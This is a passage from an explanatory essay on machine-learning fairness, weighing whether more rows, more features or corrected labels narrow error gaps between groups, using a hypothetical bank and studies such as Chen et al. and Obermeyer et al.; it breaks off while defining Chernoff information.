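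Recent results on tabular data also suggest that adding examples stops affecting fairness early, or never affects it. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) tested TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from a table of examples supplied with each query. As the number of examples grew from 100 to 5,000, accuracy rose substantially, while unfairness increased slightly and then levelled off after about 700. In *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025), fairness measures on anonymised versions of Adult, COMPAS and another census dataset remained fairly stable as the share of rows used rose from 10% to 100%. Both results agree with Zhang and Harman's earlier finding that larger training sets did not improve fairness.

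Very small datasets are an exception. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025), classifiers with a fairness correction did poorly on the 97-column Adult dataset when they were trained on fewer rows than columns, and improved as the training set grew. A bank with data on only 50 borrowers should probably buy more rows before anything else.

*Data-IQ* (2022) warns more strongly that collecting more data "might make things worse". When the experimenters added rows to two datasets, the share of ambiguous cases rose because more people had the same features as someone with a different outcome, like borrowers 5 and 6 in the small loan table. But the extra rows only revealed ambiguity that was already there. A bank with one young borrower on file would find no such conflicts, but it would be no better at predicting who repays.

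Adding examples can do harm when their labels are biased, because each new young borrower from the same files may also have a wrongly recorded default. Ceccon and colleagues simulated this bias by changing 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. When they grouped people in the Adult dataset by marital status, the gap in false negative rates was 43 points with the unmarried group in the training data and about 30 without it. Leaving out the disadvantaged group also gave a smaller gap in five of the other seven comparisons, though most of those differences were well within the variation between runs.

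Collecting more examples can also be difficult in practice. An engineer who worked on automated essay scoring told Holstein and colleagues that the team needed high-scoring essays by African American students. These were rare in the data, and finding more meant paying people to score many other essays. Another team heard from customers that its image captioner misidentified celebrities from some countries, but nobody on the team knew what those celebrities looked like. Rolf and colleagues add that seeking out a small group can subject its members to extra surveillance or sidestep their consent.

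### Rows from another source

An organisation without enough suitable records of its own may add records from elsewhere, but these may follow a different pattern. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, studied this problem with records from 12 American hospitals, using models that predict which intensive-care patients will die. They trained on 1,500 patients per hospital and tested on 400. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a patient who died as at higher risk than one who survived.

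Adding patients from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. To predict which hospitals would help, Shen and colleagues trained a second model to tell two hospitals' patients apart. The harder they were to distinguish, the better a model trained at one hospital tended to work at the other, although the correlation was only about 0.3. Differences in the patients' age, sex and race did not significantly predict how well a model would work at the other hospital. At hospital 199, adding patients from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding those from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

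The effects on fairness were larger and less predictable. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-served groups of patients, and the accuracy for the worst-served, before and after adding the three most similar hospitals:

| Hospital | Accuracy gap before | Accuracy gap after | Worst group's accuracy before | Worst group's accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 443 | 0.329 | 0.050 | 0.583 | 0.833 |
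| 199 | 0.198 | 0.448 | 0.750 | 0.500 |

The same policy nearly closed the gap at one hospital and more than doubled it at the other, where overall performance had improved. Adding a mixture from all the hospitals instead widened the gap at hospital 443 to 0.414. Shen and colleagues attribute the bad result at hospital 199 to small samples, which is plausible. Black patients made up as little as 1% of patients at some hospitals, or about four people in a test set of 400, so one changed prediction would move accuracy for that group by 25 percentage points. The figures are better evidence that the effect of outside data on a small group is hard to predict than that outside data harms the group.

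Rolf and colleagues saw a similar effect in skin-lesion images. One study had supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 were benign. Leaving them out raised the AUC from 0.890 to 0.905 on images from the other studies.

### Artificial rows

A bank that can't find more young borrowers can add artificial ones to its data. A program called a generator learns which combinations of features and outcomes occur among the real borrowers and produces rows that resemble them. *TABFAIRGDT* (2025), which presents one such generator, describes the approach as more advanced than duplicating or reweighting rows because it involves "synthesizing entirely new data". But if the generator is trained only on the bank's 200 young borrowers, the new rows add no facts about young people.

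Ma and colleagues separate the effect of artificial rows into two parts: the change in how much each combination of group and outcome counts in training, and the damage from rows that don't quite resemble real people. Neither part adds information about the group.

The bank's numbers show how the first part works. Young borrowers repay at odds of 1 to 1 (100 repayers and 100 defaulters), and older ones at 3 to 1. To give the young the same odds in the training file, a generator must add 200 artificial young repayers. With a perfect generator, the odds of repayment that an ideal model assigns to an applicant are then multiplied by

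1 + (3 − 1) × w,

where w is the young share of repayers with that applicant's features. If all such repayers are young, the odds triple, and the model approves applicants whose real chance of repaying is only 25%. If none are, nothing changes. The bank would get the same result by counting each of its 100 real young repayers three times.

This can still narrow the error gap because it makes approval easier for applicants who resemble young repayers, though some defaulters are approved as well. Ma and colleagues prove that it narrows the gap if, among other conditions, the disadvantaged group is overrepresented among the good risks just below the cut-off. The bank would need 1,400 artificial rows, more than its entire real file, to make all four combinations of group and outcome equally common. Since exact balance is often not the best compromise, Ma and colleagues also propose a method that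 tries different amounts of artificial data for each combination, checks the results on real rows, and picks the fairest option that keeps accuracy above a set level.

*Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) likewise treats artificial rows made for fairness as a way to adjust the training distribution, not as a "power-enhancing surrogate" for real data. That is, the artificial rows don't let a model detect patterns that the real sample was too small to reveal. A generator can help with that only if it adds outside knowledge, either through a correct assumption about how the features are related or through training on other people's records. Like the hospitals, a bank that trains a generator on another lender's customer records risks borrowing patterns that may not fit its own young borrowers.

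## The case for finding the source of the error first

The evidence is mixed on whether adding examples or adding features narrows the gap in error rates between groups. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, argue that a model's errors have three sources, and that adding examples reduces one while adding features reduces another. On this view, the bank should find out why its model makes more errors on one group before it buys more data of either kind.

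### Noise, variance and model bias

Suppose the bank could draw many samples of 1,000 past borrowers and train a separate model on each. The models would disagree somewhat about any given applicant. Chen and colleagues call the average of their scores the main prediction. They compare it with the optimal prediction, the best that anyone could make from the recorded features. For squared error, this is the true repayment rate among people with the applicant's features. The expected error then has three parts:

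- Noise is the error of the optimal prediction itself. It remains because people with identical features can have different outcomes, like borrowers 5 and 6 in the small loan table.
- Model bias is the squared distance between the optimal prediction and the main prediction. It arises when the type of model is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curve.
- Variance is the average squared distance between the main prediction and the individual models' predictions. It arises because each model learned from a different sample.

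Averaged over a group's members, the three parts add up to the group's error. The error gap between groups A and B is therefore the size of

Under squared loss, the expected error for group B minus that for group A equals (noise of B − noise of A) + (model bias of B − model bias of A) + (variance of B − variance of A). Each term tends to respond to a different remedy. Collecting more examples mainly reduces variance, adding informative features can reduce noise, and using a more flexible model can reduce model bias. Estimating which term contributes most to the gap therefore helps determine whether to add features or examples, or to change the model.

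In their conference slides, Chen and colleagues give a remedy for each part of the error: more rows for variance, more features for noise and a different type of model for model bias.

Chen and colleagues treat noise as the effect of unrecorded variables rather than pure chance, so recording some of those variables can reduce it. When the bank's only column was account type, the noise was 0.19 for older borrowers and 0.25 for young ones. Adding rent history lowered these figures to 0.08 and 0.09, which reduced the difference from 0.06 to 0.01.

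The theorem splits error rates into three terms, as it does squared error, but it weights noise and variance according to how the models' predictions compare with the optimal one. As a result, reducing variance can increase a group's errors. At the one-column bank, going from 20 young borrowers on file to 2,000 removes the variance but widens the gap. Their expected false negative rate rises from about 75% to 100%, because the bank approves them only when a small sample misleads it.

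### Why unequal noise leaves a gap

Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups differ in noise, a model can have an expected gap of zero only if it gets new information or has more model bias or variance than the best possible model. The best possible model makes the optimal prediction for everyone, whichever sample it trained on, so it has no model bias or variance. Each group's error is then just its noise, and the gap is the difference in noise. A model with the same features can close that gap only if its model bias or variance differs between the groups in the opposite direction. With squared error, neither can be negative, so the model has to add error, and it has to add more for the group with less noise.

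According to Chen and colleagues, most methods of enforcing fairness trade accuracy for it. They think this is justified only when the model is already close to the best possible and nobody can measure any further features. In medicine, they reject methods that equalise error rates by randomising some patients' predictions.

### An example with two purchases

Suppose a model is flexible enough to have no model bias for either group. Group A has noise of 0.10 and variance of 0.02. Group B has fewer rows and less informative features, with noise of 0.18 and variance of 0.06. The bank could buy more rows, a new feature or both:

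| Purchase | Error for A (noise + variance) | Error for B (noise + variance) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 | 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Unlimited rows | 0.10 + 0 = 0.10 | 0.18 + 0 = 0.18 | 0.08 |
| New feature | 0.09 + 0.03 = 0.12 | 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Both | 0.09 + 0 = 0.09 | 0.12 + 0 = 0.12 | 0.03 |

The new feature lowers the noise but raises the variance, because the model has more to learn from the same number of rows. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that, in general, an added feature can separate people whose data used to overlap, but fitting a model in more dimensions is harder and takes a larger dataset.

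Adding either the feature or the extra rows alone cuts the gap by 0.04, while adding both cuts it by 0.09, slightly more than the sum of the two effects. The extra rows help more when the feature is included because the feature adds variance that they can reduce.

No one can collect unlimited rows. If variance is inversely proportional to the number of rows, doubling the file would reduce the gap only to 0.10. Doubling the file and adding the new feature would reduce it to 0.055, which is lower than any number of rows could achieve alone. The gap is an incomplete measure, though, because unlimited rows would leave the same gap as the new feature alone but give both groups lower errors.

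The bank could also force the two errors to be equal. With unlimited rows and the old features, it would have to raise A's error from 0.10 to 0.18, because B's error can't fall below 0.18. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves a general version of this: when two groups have equal errors, the overall error can't be lower than the lowest error achievable for the group that is harder to predict.

### How to diagnose a model

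In practice, the bank sees only the total error for each group and has to infer the parts. Chen and colleagues begin with a learning curve for each group, which shows how its error changes as the training set grows. They train the model on random subsets of increasing size, test it each time on at least 20% of the data, and average the results over 50 repetitions. To each group's results they then fit a power law, which is the formula from Rolf and colleagues without the separate term for everyone's rows:

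error in a group ≈ α × n^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of rows, and α and β correspond to σ² and p in the earlier formula. The floor, δ, contains the noise and any model bias that extra rows can't remove.

Suppose group B's error is 0.24 with 1,000 rows, 0.21 with 2,000 and 0.195 with 4,000. Each doubling brings half the improvement of the one before, so the error is approaching 0.18. If group A's error is approaching 0.10, a gap of 0.08 will remain no matter how many rows are added from the same source.

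To separate noise from model bias, the bank can train another type of model on the same features. Noise depends on the features, not the model, so comparing the two models' gaps cancels it out. If the more flexible model has a smaller gap after allowing for variance, the other was too simple. If very different models have similar error floors, noise is the more likely explanation.

A high floor suggests that a useful feature is missing, but not which one. Chen and colleagues therefore look for clusters of people, such as those with the same occupation or illness, in which the error gap is especially large. A cluster whose outcomes vary in ways that the recorded features do not explain is a good place to look for new features, though these still have to be relevant. *Making ML systems less biased*, an article about the research from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), gives height in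 a study of IQ as an example of an irrelevant feature.

### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues tried the diagnosis on three datasets. On the first, Adult, they trained a random forest to predict high incomes without using sex as an input. The false negative rate was 45% for women and 39% for men. The gap between these rates fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 rows to 10,000. (MIT CSAIL's article says that the mistakes themselves became 40% less frequent, but the paper gives this figure for the gap.) Chen and colleagues estimate from the fitted curves that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited rows.

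Adding examples doesn't seem to narrow the gap in false positive rates between men and women. The gap was 8 percentage points in the full dataset (11% for men and 3% for women), and the estimate for unlimited examples is also 8 points.

The fall in the false negative gap may be consistent with the finding of Ceccon and colleagues that removing most of the women from Adult hardly changed that gap. Chen and colleagues varied the total number of rows, not the number of women alone, and the model may have learned from men's rows much of what predicts women's incomes.

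The search for clusters identified managers and executives, who make up 12% of the dataset. Among the high earners in these jobs, the model missed 41% of the women and 16% of the men. In all other occupations the rates were closer, at 54% and 46%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the available features explain more of the variation in managers' pay for men than for women, and that finer job categories might help. This is a reasonable guess, since "manager" covers both shop supervisors and chief executives, but they did not collect finer categories to test it.

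The second study used the notes of 25,879 intensive care patients in Boston to predict deaths in hospital. Error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up only about 3% of the sample, and not for white patients, the largest group at 71%, so a shortage of examples can't be the main reason for the differences. Death rates don't fully explain them either, because Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates (11% and 10%) but had very different error rates.

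As the training set grew, the error fell for all five groups and appeared to level off, and some of the gaps between groups narrowed. Chen and colleagues then sorted the notes into 50 topics. In the cancer topic, the error rate ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for those recorded as "other", with 25% for Black patients. In a topic on heart and artery disease, it ranged from 4% to 20%. The learning curves for the cancer patients gave little reason to expect that more examples would help, so Chen and colleagues recommended collecting laboratory results and fuller medical histories. This is the paper's clearest case for adding features, but again nobody collected them to see whether the gap would close.

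The third study suggests that adding examples would help more than adding features. The task was to predict the star ratings of 13,244 book reviews from their text, and only 18% of the reviews were of books by women. The mean squared error was 0.36 for women's books and 0.22 for men's. The two learning curves had almost equal error floors, so the gap seemed to come from variance or model bias rather than noise. Consistent with that diagnosis, adding features reduced the error but not the gap.

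In a further test, Chen and colleagues held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number for women's books from a tenth of that to 1,939. The error for women's books fell far below the error for men's. They conclude that targeted sampling might eliminate the gap.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The training data contained only 1,939 reviews of women's books, so the original model had already been trained on about as many. The improvement over that model must have come from the more equal mix or the switch to linear regression, rather than from additional reviews of women's books. The error floors, at about 0.001, are also suspiciously low. If they were right, a model with enough data could predict ratings almost perfectly, but readers who write similar reviews often give different numbers of stars.

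### How far to trust the diagnosis

Noise is hard to measure directly. Chen and colleagues applied several standard methods to the Adult dataset and got contradictory estimates. One estimate of the noise for men was between 10% and 19%, while another was 4% or less. Men's incomes were harder to predict than women's under all the methods. But base rates alone could produce much of that difference, since a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be wrong about 31% of the men and only 11% of the women.

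*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) describes a newer method that uses "soft labels", which give each case a probability instead of a yes or no. The method adjusts these probabilities to match the observed frequencies, then averages the remaining chance of error. The estimate can be wrong even when the match is perfect. Suppose the features determine every outcome and half the outcomes are positive. Giving everyone a probability of 0.5 matches the frequencies exactly, but the method would then estimate the noise at 50% when the true figure is zero. It therefore can't offer a guarantee without further assumptions. A bank would also have trouble finding soft labels, because each past loan was either repaid or not.

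Learning curves avoid the direct measurement but depend on extrapolation. Chen and colleagues ran a simulation where they knew the true noise level, and found it difficult to recover that level from curves fitted to smaller samples. Some curves also have the wrong shape. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) found that about 14% of the learning curves in a large database depart significantly from the usual pattern of steady but diminishing improvement. The share was only 3% for random forests and 5% for logistic regression, the models in the income and intensive care studies, but 28% for a simple type of neural network. These figures are based on the error over everyone. A curve for a small group rests on fewer test cases, so its floor is likely to be less certain.

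Despite these problems, extrapolation has attracted interest as legal evidence. Under American employment law, people who allege that a model discriminates may have to show that a less discriminatory one would have worked as well. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) derive a formula for how the best trade-off between a model's error and its gap in approval rates between groups changes with model size and the amount of data. A claimant could fit the formula to as few as seven small models and then estimate what a large one could achieve. The formula held up in simulations on synthetic data, even when some of its assumptions failed, but it was not tested on real data.

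The most serious limitation, which Chen and colleagues state themselves, is that they assume the labels are accurate and set aside historical bias in them. If the bank's staff wrote off young borrowers too early, a model could predict the write-offs perfectly. It would then have no noise, variance, model bias or error gap, but would still refuse young people who would have repaid.

Alloula and colleagues, whose method predicts when rebalancing the groups will help, warn that organisations could use such findings as an excuse not to invest in data on marginalised groups. A bank that finds a high error floor for young borrowers has a reason to look for better features, but the finding does not justify ending data collection.

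### The limits of a dataset and the limits of a model

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, make a different main division, between the two kinds of discrimination in the title. Aleatoric discrimination comes from the data distribution and would remain even with unlimited rows and computing power. Epistemic discrimination comes from how developers built the model and from what they did not know about the best one. The first corresponds roughly to unequal noise, and the second to unequal variance and model bias together. Chen and colleagues break down the gap of a particular model, whereas Wang and colleagues work out the highest accuracy any model could reach for each permitted size of gap, a limit they call the fairness Pareto frontier.

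Trying every possible model would take too long, so Wang and colleagues search through tables of error rates instead. Many of these tables contain error rates that no model could achieve with the given features. If the features carried no information about outcomes or groups, for example, every model would have to approve repayers and defaulters at the same rate. The algorithm finds the most accurate table that satisfies the fairness limit and checks whether the features contain enough information to achieve it. If they don't, it adds a constraint that rules out the table and tries again. After up to 20 rounds, it returns an upper estimate of the frontier.

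On Adult and COMPAS, two existing fairness methods came close to the frontier. Wang and colleagues conclude that developing more such methods for these standard datasets will bring diminishing returns. However, they trained the models on each entire dataset and tested them on cases from the same data. They did this to remove the error that comes from a limited sample, so the result does not show that variance is harmless in practice.

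Their second experiment comes closer to the bank's choice. They erased 10% of men's feature values in Adult and 10%, 50% or 70% of women's, and filled the blanks with the most common value. They did the same with white and Black defendants in COMPAS. As the disadvantaged group lost more information, the frontier fell, and so did the accuracy of the fairness method they tested, even though the number of rows stayed the same. This is good evidence that poor features for one group limit what any algorithm can achieve. It is weaker evidence for buying a new column, because erasing known values at random differs from adding a fact that nobody has recorded.

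*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) describes the models on such a frontier for yes-or-no decisions. They estimate each person's probability of a good outcome and apply a separate cut-off to each group. Some may even need an upper cut-off, which at the bank would mean refusing the applicants most likely to repay. No system that uses the same features can achieve a better trade-off, so a bank that finds these rules unacceptable has to accept a worse trade-off or obtain other features.

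Than's three theorems follow the same division that Chen and colleagues use. The first, on equal errors, concerns noise. The third replaces the lowest error that any model could achieve with the lowest that the chosen type of model could, and so covers model bias. The second concerns finite samples and is less convincing. Than takes it to show that learning from limited data produces unequal errors even when a perfect rule exists, but it establishes only that, in the worst case, the expected ratio of one group's error to the other's is at least 1/4. Equal errors give a ratio of 1, which also satisfies that bound.

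Noise can be unequal even when every group's data are equally good. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2019) shows that adding the same amount of random error to everyone's features can produce unequal losses, even with unlimited rows. For example, if the bank records incomes inaccurately, a model will rely on them less and its predictions will move closer to the average borrower's, which does most harm to a group whose incomes are far from average. On three real datasets, the inaccurate features widened the gap in losses when the groups had different distributions but not when the distributions were similar. Measuring an existing column more accurately may therefore help as much as adding a new one.

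A single feature also rarely helps every group equally. In *Maximin Relative Improvement*, Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) predicted the incomes of full-time workers in each American state using one feature at a time: age, education, marital status or householder status. They compared men with women and white with non-white workers, for a total of 400 combinations of state, feature and comparison. In 73% of these, the feature could reduce one group's error by at least a quarter more than the other's, and in 26% by more than twice as much. In North Dakota, age could improve predictions about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Adding a feature can therefore reduce noise for every group and still widen the gap between their errors.

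*Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) describes a way to test for this without relying on one trained model. The method estimates how unfair decisions would be if they followed the true relationship between features and outcomes. It is meant to separate unfairness in the data source from the chance effects of a small sample. The estimate depends on which features are included, so a bank could use it to compare sets of features.

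Finally, a difference in noise is not necessarily unfair. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model usually performs differently across groups when the groups differ. Young and old borrowers with the same features might be equally likely to repay, but more of the young might have features that leave the outcome in doubt. The paper recommends adjusting for such differences before treating a gap as a fault in the model. At the bank, the gap might vanish if we compared borrowers with similar features. A column that resolved the doubtful cases would still tend to help the young most, because more of them are in doubt.

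## The case that neither remedy reaches the bias

Some critics say that the bias often lies in the recorded outcomes, which Chen and colleagues treat as true in their diagnosis. Other critics accept the records and argue that the groups do differ, so an accurate model will treat them differently however much data it has. On either view, the bank could waste its money on both more examples and more features.

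### When the labels are wrong

A second hypothetical bank has a file on 400 borrowers, 200 of them over 25 and 200 aged 25 or under. In each group, 160 people (80%) repaid. A quarter of each group has irregular wages. These borrowers repay as often as the others but tend to pay an instalment late. The bank writes off young borrowers sooner than older ones, so it has recorded 30 of the 40 young repayers with irregular wages as defaulters.

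Suppose the bank approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 50%. At first it uses only account type, which reveals the age group. Older borrowers score 0.80 and young ones 0.65 (130 recorded repayers out of 200), so the bank approves everyone. It then buys data on whether borrowers' wages are regular. Only 10 of the 50 young borrowers with irregular wages have a recorded repayment, so they now score 0.20 and the bank refuses them all. Everyone else scores 0.80.

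| Features | Older borrowers' error rate, by the record | Young borrowers' error rate, by the record | Older borrowers' true error rate | Young borrowers' true error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account type | 20% | 35% | 20% | 20% |
| Account type and wages | 20% | 20% | 20% | 35% |

By the bank's own test, the new column closes an error gap of 15 percentage points. In reality it opens one.

Adding more rows would only reinforce the mistake. A file ten times as large would have 100 recorded repayments among 500 young borrowers with irregular wages, which is still 20%.

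Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove a general rule about adding features when the label is only a stand-in for the true outcome. If there are enough rows for sampling error not to matter, then

rise in true squared error = fall in squared error on the recorded label − 2C,

where C is the average covariance between the new scores and the true outcome among people with the same old features. At the second bank, wages have nothing to do with true repayment, so C is zero. The young group's squared error on the recorded label falls by 0.0675, and its true squared error rises by the same amount, from 0.1825 to 0.25.

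In simple models, a feature does harm if it is unrelated to the true outcome, or if its correlations with the recorded and true outcomes have opposite signs. But Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that more features still help when the record differs from the truth only by random error unrelated to anyone's features. Random clerical errors are therefore a much weaker objection to adding features than a rule that is stricter with young people.

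### A health programme that predicted cost

The best-known real case comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The programme is meant for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicts how much a patient will cost in the coming year. Its features come from the previous year's insurance claims and include age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race.

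Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital with the patients' later costs and medical records. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

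The algorithm looked fair when judged by cost, the label it was trained to predict. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to barriers to care and to how the health system treats Black patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity test as a reliable measure.

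They then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label:

| Outcome the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

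Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share without adding any rows or features. It also made the prediction of cost less accurate, which matters only if the programme's purpose is to manage cost.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Replacing the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost cut the excess to 7,758, a fall of 84%. This was a trial, and the paper describes a wider release only as a goal. Still, because only the label changed, the result is much stronger evidence for changing labels than most of the evidence for adding features.

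### What later studies add

The hospital case shows that a new label can help, but it doesn't show that extra features do harm when the old label is kept. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on an artificial version of the hospital's data released by Obermeyer's team. They compared a model that predicted cost from 150 features with one that used only 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. Whatever the size of the programme, the model with fewer features selected more Black patients and more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

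Such a test is often impossible because nobody has recorded the true outcome. In a second study, of 25,918 people arrested for felonies, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate who went on to offend. Adding a column for heavily policed areas made predictions of offending worse when they assumed that people arrested there were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with the same number of arrests. This could be true because people build up a given arrest record with fewer offences where there are more police. The column helped when they assumed that people in those areas were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The arrest data alone can't show which assumption is right.

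Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, found the same pattern in 1,112 applications to a master's programme. They treated the admissions officers' scores, which run from 4 to 20, as the truth, then created a biased label by raising men's scores and lowering women's. One model used 396 features that admissions staff considered relevant, such as coursework and work experience. A second model used those features plus about a thousand numbers that a language model had extracted from the application documents. The second model predicted the biased scores better than the first did, but predicted the original scores worse.

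This is evidence against adding every available feature, but not against adding relevant ones. But choosing relevant features is only a partial defence. When Isley and colleagues instead simulated a bias in favour of economics, business and engineering graduates, the quality of the admitted class fell as the bias grew, even with the 396 features. The applicant's subject was one of those features, and although it is a legitimate one, the model could learn the unfair preference from it.

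Wrong labels can also do more damage than missing rows. When Ceccon and colleagues changed a fifth of the high-earning women in Adult's training data to low earners, the gap in false negative rates rose from 8 percentage points to 21, the same gap as when they deleted every woman from the training data. But the same change raised the gap in COMPAS only from 17 points to 21 and left it at 5 in Folktables. In those datasets, the other features predict race much less accurately than they predict sex in Adult, so a model is less able to apply the false labels to one group alone.

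### When the groups really differ

*The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (Poe and El Mestari, 2023) argues almost the reverse, that unequal outcomes may be accurate. It says that all the field's definitions of fairness amount to similar outcomes for different groups. But a good model trained on a representative sample will reproduce whatever differences exist in the population, so, the paper argues, making the outcomes more similar than that requires introducing inaccuracy.

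They accuse Dutta and colleagues, whose model of added features assumes that the labels are true, of "falling into the trap of thinking" that unequal outcomes must come from inaccuracy, in this case from missing features. They also criticise Chen and colleagues' targeted sampling because it makes the training data less representative. They add that if the aim is equal outcomes, buying data is a waste of money, since existing techniques can adjust the data or the decisions directly, and a quota would work as well.

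This is a strong argument against using new data to equalise decision rates. If the first bank's records are true, even a perfect model has a disparate impact of only 0.67, and adding rows or columns will not bring an accurate model to parity. The criticism applies with some force to Feffer and colleagues, who recommended more features after judging datasets partly by disparate impact.

The argument is much weaker if fairness means equal error rates. A perfect model makes no errors in either group, whatever their base rates. An imperfect model can also become both more accurate and fairer in this sense. Rent histories made the first bank's decisions more accurate and closed its gap in error rates, although the groups' repayment rates still differed. Poe and El Mestari say that accuracy and fairness can go together only where groups have equal outcomes to begin with, but that is wrong if fairness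 means equal error rates.

Real differences between groups do restrict what an imperfect model can achieve. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) explains that if base rates differ, a model generally can't have equal error rates and also give its predictions the same meaning in both groups. For example, among the borrowers the first bank approves on their rent histories, 96% of the older ones repay, compared with 90% of the young. Perfect prediction is one of the few exceptions to this conflict, so the bank has a reason to want better features even if the groups really differ.

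The objection to targeted sampling is also overstated. Rolf and colleagues showed that oversampling a small group can reduce error across the whole population, and the bank can still test the result on a representative sample.

Poe and El Mestari support their case by applying several standard fairness techniques to three artificial datasets. The techniques brought the groups' distributions closer together and distorted the original data, sometimes drastically. One would expect this from programs designed to remove group differences. They report changes in the data rather than prediction errors, and they added no features, so the experiment doesn't test the policy they criticise.

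### Telling the two situations apart

Ceccon and colleagues concede that a false difference and a real one can look the same in a table. The most useful evidence is a measure of the outcome that doesn't depend on the people or rules that produced the label. In the hospital study, blood tests and blood pressure readings confirmed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

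The second bank could check the final balances of 100 random borrowers from each group. It should find that about 15 of the 35 young people recorded as defaulters had repaid, but none of the 20 older ones had, which would point to biased labels. If the balances matched the records in both groups, the recorded difference in default rates would probably be real. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend using a small set of true labels to choose features, even when the set is too small to train a model. At the second bank, the check would show that the wage column improves predictions of the record but worsens predictions of actual repayment.

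If no independent measure exists, the bank can train the model separately on several plausible labels, such as a write-off, a loss after one year and the final balance, and compare who gets approved. A large change, like the one in the hospital study, means that the choice of label matters, but the bank still won't know which label is right.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical test meant to separate bias that more samples or features can reduce from bias that requires a new label. Among people with the same label, the test compares how hard each group's data are for a program to learn. On 1,024 patients from the hospital data, this difficulty differed clearly between Black and white patients labelled high-risk when the label was cost, but not when it was chronic conditions. This is encouraging,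 but the researchers already knew the right answer, and a real difference between groups could presumably trigger the same warning.

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) looks for suspect labels in medical and other images by comparing them with a model's most confident predictions. Its correction works only if someone has correctly identified which group has the cleaner labels, so it too relies on outside knowledge.

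Missing features can also be mistaken for biased labels. Amazon built a hiring model that penalised CVs containing the word "women's", and most people blamed prejudice in past hiring decisions. Isley and colleagues point out that a model could do the same with fair labels if it lacked job-relevant features that are correlated with sex. In their own data, before they added any bias, the model based on document text slightly favoured women over otherwise identical men. With the 396 relevant features, the difference practically disappeared. Adding features is the right remedy in such a case.

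A dataset can also contain both false and real differences between groups. If 20 of the young borrowers the first bank recorded as defaulting actually repaid, 10 of the 25 percentage points between the groups' repayment rates are false and 15 are real. Correcting the labels would remove the false 10 points. Because of the other 15, a perfectly accurate model would still approve the two groups at different rates, and the bank or its regulator would have to decide whether to accept that.

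## When an extra feature narrows the gap between groups and when it widens it

Even if the bank has checked its labels and trusts them, a new feature can narrow the gap in error rates between young and older borrowers, leave it unchanged or widen it. The result depends on how much the feature adds to what the bank already knows about each age group, and on how many errors the model made about each group before.

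### When a feature adds information

A model can be accurate about a group only if the group's repayers and defaulters look different in the data. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, call this difference separability and measure it with Chernoff information, a quantity from information theory. Write P₀(x) for the share of a group's defaulters who have the features x, and P₁(x) for the share of its repayers who have them. The group's Chernoff information is

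C = −ln [smallest value of Σ P₀(x)^(1 − u) × P₁(x)^u],

where the sum runs over every combination of features and u can be any number between 0 and 1. If repayers and defaulters have the same mix of features, the sum is 1 and C is zero. The less they overlap, the smaller the sum and the larger C.

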